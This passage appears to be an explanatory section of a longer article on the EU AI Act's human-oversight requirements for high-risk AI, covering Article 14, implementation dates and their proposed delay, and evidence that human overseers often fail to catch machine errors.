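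### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as many medical devices and systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside these rules.

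The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

People need the power to override a system, but the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had it and seldom used it well enough. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since some of the Volvo test drivers crashed despite their training. The Act does not specify what share of a system's errors an overseer must catch. An organisation could measure the share its overseers do catch by planting harmless test errors.
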